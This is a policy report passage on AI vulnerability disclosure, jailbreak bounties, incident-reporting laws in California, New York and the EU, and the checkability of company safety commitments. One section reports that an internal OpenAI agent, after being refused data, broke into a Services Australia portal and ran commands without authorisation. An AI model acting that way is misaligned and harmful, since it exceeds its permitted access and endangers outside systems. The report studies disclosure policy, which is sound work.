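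OpenAI keeps broad exceptions, though. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if it thinks the maintainer is unlikely to act or has been too slow. It may also publish if the two sides disagree materially about severity or the fix, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. It doesn't need consent to share information with CISA and similar bodies in other countries. OpenAI generally does not take part in bug bounties. It gives no reason, but this lets it avoid confidentiality terms like those it imposes on its own bounty participants.

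Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline for publishing flaws, which is currently 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish those of critical or high severity after 30 days and all others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. It may allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.

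If the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to refer the case to an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. After a patch appears, it generally waits 30 days before releasing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. When a flaw affects many projects at once, it aims to notify all of them before disclosing it publicly. The researcher with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would like to do the same, but the biological bounty's NDA makes this difficult.

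These deadlines may be hard to meet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent many without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. Even so, maintainers have a large backlog. At a forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described growing workloads in checking and fixing flaws. This supports OpenAI's case for giving maintainers more time. The argument for short deadlines is that attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws while maintainers work through the backlog.

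Anthropic keeps a public ledger that records these flaws without revealing them. For each finding, the ledger lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match the hash. A similar ledger for jailbreaks would let researchers prove when they reported a finding and let outsiders count reports, without giving attackers a usable prompt.

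### Secrecy under Project Glasswing

Anthropic had to revise its confidentiality rules for Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find and fix vulnerabilities. When the project began in April 2026, partners had to keep their findings within the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

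In May, Anthropic told partners that they could now generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their discretion, including with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. Anthropic said there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA and that partners had asked for the confidentiality terms in their agreements, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Techzine adds that partners feared becoming targets for attackers.

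That fear is reasonable while a flaw remains unpatched, but partners have published findings responsibly. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, Mozilla disclosed in May that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla had already patched. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, published 26 in a single advisory.

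Gottheimer was writing about software vulnerabilities, but his objection applies equally to the NDA in Anthropic's biological bounty, which also stops someone who knows about a danger from warning others who could act on it. Anthropic has relaxed the confidentiality terms for its Glasswing partners but still requires the NDA for biological jailbreaks.

### Terms for others and terms for themselves

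Anthropic gives itself more freedom to publish than it gives outside researchers. The table compares its forthcoming rules for flaws in other people's software with those of its two main bounties.

| Question | Anthropic reports a flaw to others, from 2027 | An outsider reports a technical flaw to Anthropic | An outsider reports a jailbreak through the biological bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may the finder publish? | After 30 or 45 days by default | After written confirmation, with no deadline | Only with Anthropic's consent |
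| What if the recipient doesn't reply? | Referral to a coordinator after 15 days | No stated route | No stated route |
| Who judges severity? | Usually the maintainer | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because it also concerns ordinary technical flaws. Anthropic can install fixes on its own servers, so it should find a deadline easier to meet than a volunteer who maintains open-source software would, though it might argue that this control also gives customers less need to know about the flaws. On severity, at least, Anthropic is fairly consistent, because it usually accepts the maintainer's judgement and expects outsiders to accept its own.

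At OpenAI, the difference is mostly in who has discretion. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws in other people's software, but it decides for itself when a maintainer has been too slow, which a participant in its biological bounty cannot do about OpenAI. OpenAI also states that its outbound disclosure policy creates no contract and that it may depart from the policy, while the participant must sign an NDA.

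Both companies have good reason to be stricter about biological jailbreaks than about software flaws, but they don't need to be the only ones who know about the jailbreaks. Anthropic could extend its own 15-day rule to bounty participants and let them take an unanswered report to an agreed coordinator, who would keep the method secret.

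## What companies tell governments, other developers and the public

When a company learns of a serious jailbreak, other developers may need to know because their models may have the same weakness, and a government may want to prepare for misuse. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have written rules on what AI developers should report, but these rules cover incidents rather than flaws, which are most of what outside researchers find.

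### Flaws and incidents

A flaw could lead to harm, whereas an incident is an event in which harm or loss of control occurred or nearly occurred. A researcher who shows a company a universal jailbreak has reported a flaw. An incident occurs if someone then uses the jailbreak to make a poison and a person falls ill.

If companies must report only incidents, they don't have to report a jailbreak until somebody gets hurt. A duty to report only flaws could miss incidents too. When an agent deletes a year of email, for example, it may take weeks to find the flaw responsible.

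The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants separate channels for incident reporting and information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and the Forum thinks it suits near misses and early warning signs better. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, officials might overlook the serious cases. Companies would also share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report.

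Both concerns are reasonable, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. A reporting duty could also be much narrower than "every anomaly". A rule limited to universal jailbreaks for biological weapons would probably produce a manageable number of reports. Since 2020, US federal agencies have had to tell CISA about software flaws likely to affect others. Governments also act on flaws that have harmed nobody, as the US government did with Fable 5.

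### What frameworks promise governments

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what AI companies had promised to tell governments. It found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Two of the five had promised to notify a government about a dangerous model.

| Company | Event that triggers notice | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
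| Google DeepMind, framework 3.0 | A model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | None | "Appropriate government authorities" |
| Anthropic, policy before the 2026 rewrite | A model needs stronger protections than Anthropic's ASL-2 Standard | None | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" |
| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | No commitment found | None | None |

Google DeepMind's clause leaves almost every decision about disclosure to the company. Google DeepMind assesses whether the model has reached the threshold, which it calls a critical capability level, and whether the risk is material and unmitigated. If so, it "aims" to share relevant information, but only if this will make frontier AI safer. It could comply by telling an agency very little, or by concluding that telling anyone wouldn't help.

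The clause does have one advantage for a researcher with a jailbreak. If a filter was all that kept a model's risk under control, a jailbreak that defeated the filter could leave the risk unmitigated, and the clause would then apply. Anthropic's clause was firmer, since Anthropic said it "will notify" the government, but it depended on the model's capabilities. Once Anthropic had told the government that a model needed stronger protections, it would not have had to notify the government again if those protections failed.

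OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident plans and could quickly roll back or restrict a model. Neither measure commits the company to telling anyone about an incident. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does cover external reporting of "critical safety incidents", a term from California law.

According to the Future of Life Institute, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users. Companies might therefore have to report a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to produce unlawful content, even if it harms nobody. However, the rule is meant to control information rather than to prevent catastrophes. Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at relevant government agencies.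 That is more specific than anything the institute found at the five Western companies, but it comes from Z.ai's own answer to a survey.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can warn each other under an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that they may share:

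- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into frontier models or manipulate them without authorisation. Members might share details of likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously.

The Forum named six participating members in May 2026: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a developer that hears about a jailbreak can train its filters against it or add it to its own tests, but can't use the material just to build a more capable model.

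Little is known about how much companies share. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks, and have used this information to improve their models' safety. The Forum gives no count of reports and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. The exchange is confidential, which may be why Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI study found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors.

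An outside researcher can't rely on the agreement to get her report to every affected developer. Suppose she tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that also works on models from Google and xAI. OpenAI may pass the report on to Google, but the agreement is voluntary, and xAI is not a Forum member. The Forum's public descriptions mention no way for her to find out whether anyone passed it on.

The Forum intends to test sharing information with other frontier developers and to explore doing so with governments. Admitting more companies would help researchers more if members also agreed to pass on every severe jailbreak that affects another developer.

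### Incident reporting in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
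3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out the behaviour.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model is likely to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

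New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition but requires companies to report within 72 hours. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislators secured the shorter deadline. They also made it run from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait until it is certain.

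The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm.

| Point | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
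| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | Covered by the shorter deadlines |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
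| Starts | In force | 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Must a company report a serious jailbreak that has harmed no one? | No | No | Not as an incident |

A universal jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons advice but has harmed nobody fits none of the four kinds of reportable incident in California or New York law. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a user bypassing the model's safeguards.

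Some harmful jailbreaks fall outside the definition as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. If criminals jailbroke a model and directed it to attack a hospital network, the developer might not have to report it.

Under the EU Code, a jailbreak that causes no harm is at most a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code calls for information on near misses only when they are part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident. If an incident follows, the company has to analyse its root cause, including any circumvention of safeguards. The AI Office would then learn about the jailbreak, but too late to prevent the harm. The Office might learn about it earlier from the company's general reports on how it assesses and reduces risk, since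 the Code also requires continuous monitoring after release.

These rules do give outsiders some ways to report problems. California and New York must each set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review companies' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The EU Code has companies tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. California and New York also require developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new frontier model. A researcher could use it to report a jailbreak, but neither law requires the company to answer.

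New York's new office could go further, because it may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. If it required reports of flaws, it would have to decide which flaws were serious enough to report. The severity scales that Anthropic and the Forum are drafting could provide a threshold for cyber jailbreaks, but not for biological ones.

### What reaches the public

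The public mostly hears what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute lists a series of reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe misuse of their models and how they responded, along with a similar report from Google. It found no such reports from Meta on frontier models. The published reports inform readers about attackers, but they cover cases the company has caught, and companies are not obliged to mention a jailbreak that still works.

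The new laws will make only limited information public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will do something similar from 2028. Keeping technical details private is sensible, but a hospital won't be able to learn from anonymous totals whether it should worry about the model it uses.

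### Employees as reporters

If a company neither acts on a serious report nor discloses it, its employees may be the only people who know. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already offers its staff an anonymous reporting channel and protection from retaliation. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must update the person who made the report monthly and share reports and responses with its officers and directors quarterly.

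According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee in California is protected from retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, including a failure to report an incident or to follow the company's own framework. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

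An engineer might discover that her employer has shelved an outsider's report of a universal jailbreak. If the company's framework promises to keep its filter to a certain standard, and the jailbreak shows that the filter falls short, she can report a violation. If the framework makes no such promise, she has to rely on the second tier, which is open to her only if her job qualifies. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The institute worries that this requirement will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can estimate such numbers with much confidence.

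SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms, although companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a trivial sum for these companies, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. The threat of a lawsuit may deter them more, partly because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

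S. 8828 has no section on whistleblowers, but the institute notes that New York law already covers dangers to even a single person. In the EU, companies that sign the Code remain subject to the whistleblower directive. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* still saw a gap, and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office for anonymous communication with whistleblowers.

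### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A company may have to respond to an incident caused by its own model, as OpenAI did after a break-in in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

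Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
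| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the incident |

None of OpenAI's published frameworks clearly required it to tell Australia sooner. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to notify governments, and OpenAI's May 2026 framework deals with critical safety incidents. The Medicare breach almost certainly did not meet California's definition of such an incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches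 is the closest fit, but OpenAI could have argued that the breach wasn't serious because Australian officials rated its impact as low.

Even if the incident rules in California, New York or the EU had clearly applied, they would have required OpenAI to report to the authorities there. None of them requires a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into. OpenAI did eventually warn Services Australia, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

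But OpenAI reported an incident as if it were a flaw. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia therefore handled it as a tip, and its staff spent days checking that the vulnerability was real before escalating it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes Kwon explaining that his colleagues saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The agency needed the description of the flaw to fix it, but it also needed someone senior to know at once that an AI agent had already exploited it.

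The delay before the email is harder to excuse, because a company can send a short warning first and the analysis later. The EU Code asks for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and California lets companies amend their reports. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the Frontier Model Forum similarly argues for reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. But in the Medicare case, the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, with a vulnerability that anyone might have found.

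Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations before it fully understands what happened, and it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past tests goes back to November 2025, so the company may find more incidents.

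The tabled messages also show that the Australian government was in no hurry to tell the public. Staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he called it "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy described its impact as relatively minor.

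Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI supports, and may introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The reporting rule would have to specify who receives a report as well as when it is due. A deadline alone would not have fixed the problem in September, when nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the day the prime minister's office heard about it.

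## Whether the commitments can be checked and enforced

A company's promise to tell a government about a dangerous flaw does little for the public if only the company knows whether it kept the promise. Most promises about reports from outsiders have this weakness, usually because they are worded vaguely.

### What makes a commitment checkable

A reader can check a commitment if it specifies an act and a date, and if carrying it out leaves public evidence. The act has to be definite enough that the company's supporters and critics would agree on whether it had happened. If there is no date, the company can always say it is still working on it, and outsiders have to take the company's word if there is no public evidence. Sentences from three companies' documents vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

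| Promise | Named act | Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Yes | Within six months of the last report | The report itself |
| Inflection, 2023 policy: it intends to open its bounty "more widely to the public" | Partly, since a longer list of invited researchers might count | End of 2023 | Only if the bounty became fully public |
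| Google DeepMind, framework 3.0: it aims to share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities" | Partly, since the company decides what is relevant | None | None, because the sharing is private |

Anthropic's sentence passes, although readers can check only that a report appeared, not whether it was candid. It also doesn't cover outsiders who find flaws. The same policy's promise about bug bounties is much harder to check, because it has no date and Anthropic itself judges whether its later measures are "equally or more robust". A checkable version would require Anthropic to publish each quarter how many universal jailbreaks outsiders reported, how many it confirmed and how long the fixes took.

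A company can also publish a checkable goal without committing to meet it. Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap but says these are not "hard commitments".

### Sixteen companies and the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to check whether companies had kept the 2023 pledge, although the pledge mostly didn't require them to show what they had done. Sixteen companies had joined by then: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

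The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the pledge. They then searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

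The two scorers, who had the same instructions, initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording, which suggests that many of the promises did not specify a concrete action.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, possibly because they did more or because large developers publish more. The average for third-party reporting, which covers the promise about bounties, was 34.4%. Eight companies scored zero: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

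The 34.4% score probably understates how well the companies kept this commitment. Wang and colleagues gave one point for setting up a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI systems to an existing bounty. The pledge offered these as alternatives, so a company that did only one had kept it but received half the points. This happened to Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta. If one point were enough, eight of the sixteen companies would pass. The scoring also favoured Anthropic, which earned both points for a single 2024 announcement about its bounty.

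Inflection scored 36.7% overall, or 11 points out of 30. The appendix gives its two scores for third-party reporting:

- For setting up a bounty, contest or prize, it received a point because its October 2023 policy described the closed pilot.
- For including AI systems in an existing bounty, it received nothing, because it had no existing bounty.

Inflection therefore lost a point for not extending something it didn't have. But four of its 11 points were for marking AI-generated audio and images, which its main models did not produce. The point for the pilot is based only on Inflection's own description, so it is better evidence that Inflection announced a bounty than that the bounty worked.

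### Missing evidence and missing practice

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have done what it promised. Inflection, for example, said it had commissioned outside experts to attack its models, but it scored zero for external red-teaming because it gave no further details. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty without saying that the bounty covered AI, so it received no point either.

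Companies sometimes have good reasons to disclose little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. They also point out that almost none of the commitments required publication.

Non-disclosure is a less convincing explanation for low scores on bounties. Wang and colleagues find these scores surprising because companies that want reports have a natural reason to advertise. A company might still run a private bounty that leaves no trace, but a zero on third-party reporting is a fairly good sign that it offered no bounty to the general public. We may learn little about a company's security from a zero on protecting weights.

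Journalists can sometimes get missing information by asking the companies. A year after the pledge, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. All but Inflection responded, according to Wang and colleagues.

The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They suggest, for instance, that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about them. Such a page still relies on the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to test.

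### The argument for specifying vulnerability handling

Wang and colleagues want precise commitments in general. Applied to frontier safety frameworks and outside reports, the critics' argument has five premises.

1. Outsiders find flaws that bear on whether a model's safeguards are good enough.
2. What happens to a report depends on practical details, such as who receives it, how fast staff act and who decides whether the model stays available.
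3. A company that leaves these details open will settle them case by case, often when an honest answer would be expensive.
4. Outsiders can hold a company only to promises that they can check.
5. The framework is the right place for these promises, because it governs decisions about releasing models.

If all five are true, frameworks should specify how the company handles outside reports.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received only an automated reply. The third is plausible, but most of the evidence for it concerns incentives, and outsiders rarely see how staff decide individual cases. A company can also act well without a written duty. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks, though it did so under heavy pressure from the US government.

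The fourth premise is slightly too strong, since employees and regulators may see evidence that the public can't. Companies have the most room to disagree with the fifth.

### Three replies

For ordinary security flaws, companies' bounty and disclosure policies already do much of what a framework commitment would do. Anthropic's terms, for example, give researchers an address for reports, a three-day deadline for acknowledgement and a safe harbour, and repeating these in a framework would add nothing. But most of these policies exclude jailbreaks. The policies also don't specify when staff must tell the people responsible for releases that a safeguard has failed, which belongs in the framework rather than on a bounty page.

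Companies can also change separate policies without revising the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to confirm a plan for fixing a flaw. A framework could set a few minimum terms and leave the rest to the programme, so the company could still change its bounty platform or rewards without formally revising the framework.

Another reply is that detailed commitments go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's record supports this. In 2024 Anthropic removed a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because research could make such methods obsolete. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize", twice since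 February 2026. It now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

This is a good reason to leave a jailbreak severity formula out of a framework, but not to leave out who receives a report or how soon they must reply, since those terms don't depend on the latest research. If a deadline turns out to be wrong, as the three-month interval did, the company can change it. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between April and July 2026, so revising a framework is evidently not very burdensome. Anthropic also sets deadlines when it wants to, such as asking outside reviewers to comment within 30 days.

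The third reply is that publishing some details helps attackers. If a company published the exact score at which its filter blocks a request, people could adjust their prompts until the prompts scored just below it. Companies should keep such details private, along with detailed rubrics for biological jailbreaks.

An attacker gains almost nothing, however, from learning that the company acknowledges reports within three days or that a named officer reviews severe ones. He might infer from a promise to fix every universal jailbreak within 30 days how long a stolen method would last, but he could learn much the same by testing the method regularly. Where secrecy is justified, a company can publish the procedure and withhold the sensitive numbers. On this evidence, the replies justify leaving some details out of a framework, but not omitting the subject altogether.

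### A promise becomes a legal duty

Until recently, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked embarrassment. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the developer's own framework.

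The law lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of third parties to assess both, protection of model weights, and responses to critical safety incidents. Handling flaws reported by outsiders is not on the list, though a company could discuss it under safeguards or third-party assessment.

The state can enforce a company's promise to acknowledge jailbreak reports within three days if the promise is in this framework. Breaking a promise that appears only on the bounty page is not in itself a breach of the framework, though other laws, such as those on contracts or deceptive advertising, might apply. Researchers can't enforce the framework themselves, because only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

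SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, even outside the framework, about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its biological filter has withstood all expert testing, while a bounty participant bound by a non-disclosure agreement has a universal jailbreak that still works. That announcement could break the law. The prohibition does not cover a promise that the company made honestly but later failed to keep.

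A company can have more than one document that looks like a framework. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other legal requirements, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The scaling policy contains Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against jailbreaks, including bug bounties, as robust as before. Anthropic evidently does not regard that policy as the document it must follow under SB 53. A court might disagree, since the law defines a framework broadly enough to include other documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, but researchers shouldn't rely on a court doing so.

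Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep its voluntary scaling policy separate from its compliance framework. It can use the voluntary policy for ideas that go beyond the law, and that policy defines catastrophic risk differently. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, which are not among the scaling policy's four thresholds. But readers now have to know which document contains a promise before they can tell whether the state might enforce it. The same is true of OpenAI's two frameworks.

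### Does the law reward vagueness?

The law gives companies some incentive to keep their frameworks vague, and it does little to counter that incentive on vulnerability reporting. A company that promises to reply to outside reports within three days and takes five may face a penalty. If its framework says only that staff will respond "as appropriate", a violation is much harder to prove, and if the framework doesn't mention outside reports, the company has no commitment to violate. A lawyer advising the company therefore has a reason to remove deadlines.

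The incentive is weaker on the ten required topics, because a developer that fails to publish a compliant document also faces a penalty. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach, so a general description might be enough. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

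A company must earn more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. A penalty this small probably won't deter a company from making a promise it values, but it also can't guarantee that the company keeps it. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

Vagueness was common before the law existed. SaferAI's low scores in 2025 were for frameworks written when no state could fine companies for a breach, and xAI removed its specific thresholds a month before California's governor signed the bill. The law can't be the main reason these frameworks were imprecise, though it may discourage precision. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by making the handling of outside reports an eleventh required topic and requiring companies to include at least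 certain details, such as a contact, a response time and annual figures. Companies would then also take a legal risk by saying nothing.

### What an audit could add

Audits could help show whether companies keep promises that the public can't check, including promises to inform governments privately. An auditor with access to a company's records could check how long staff took to answer outside reports, even if the company published no figures.

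California's law requires companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not require an audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Illinois requires an audit. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like the 2023 pledge, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

Anthropic has committed to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its scaling policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time but could not judge whether its filters were good enough. Audits make precise promises more credible, but the policy sets no deadline for answering jailbreak reports, so a reviewer could not find Anthropic late in answering one.

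### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Developers can also withdraw a precise commitment. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The word "implicitly" left some room for argument, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

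The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies finished.

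The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but this had mostly not happened. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

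Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Outsiders can't easily check whether either condition is met, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

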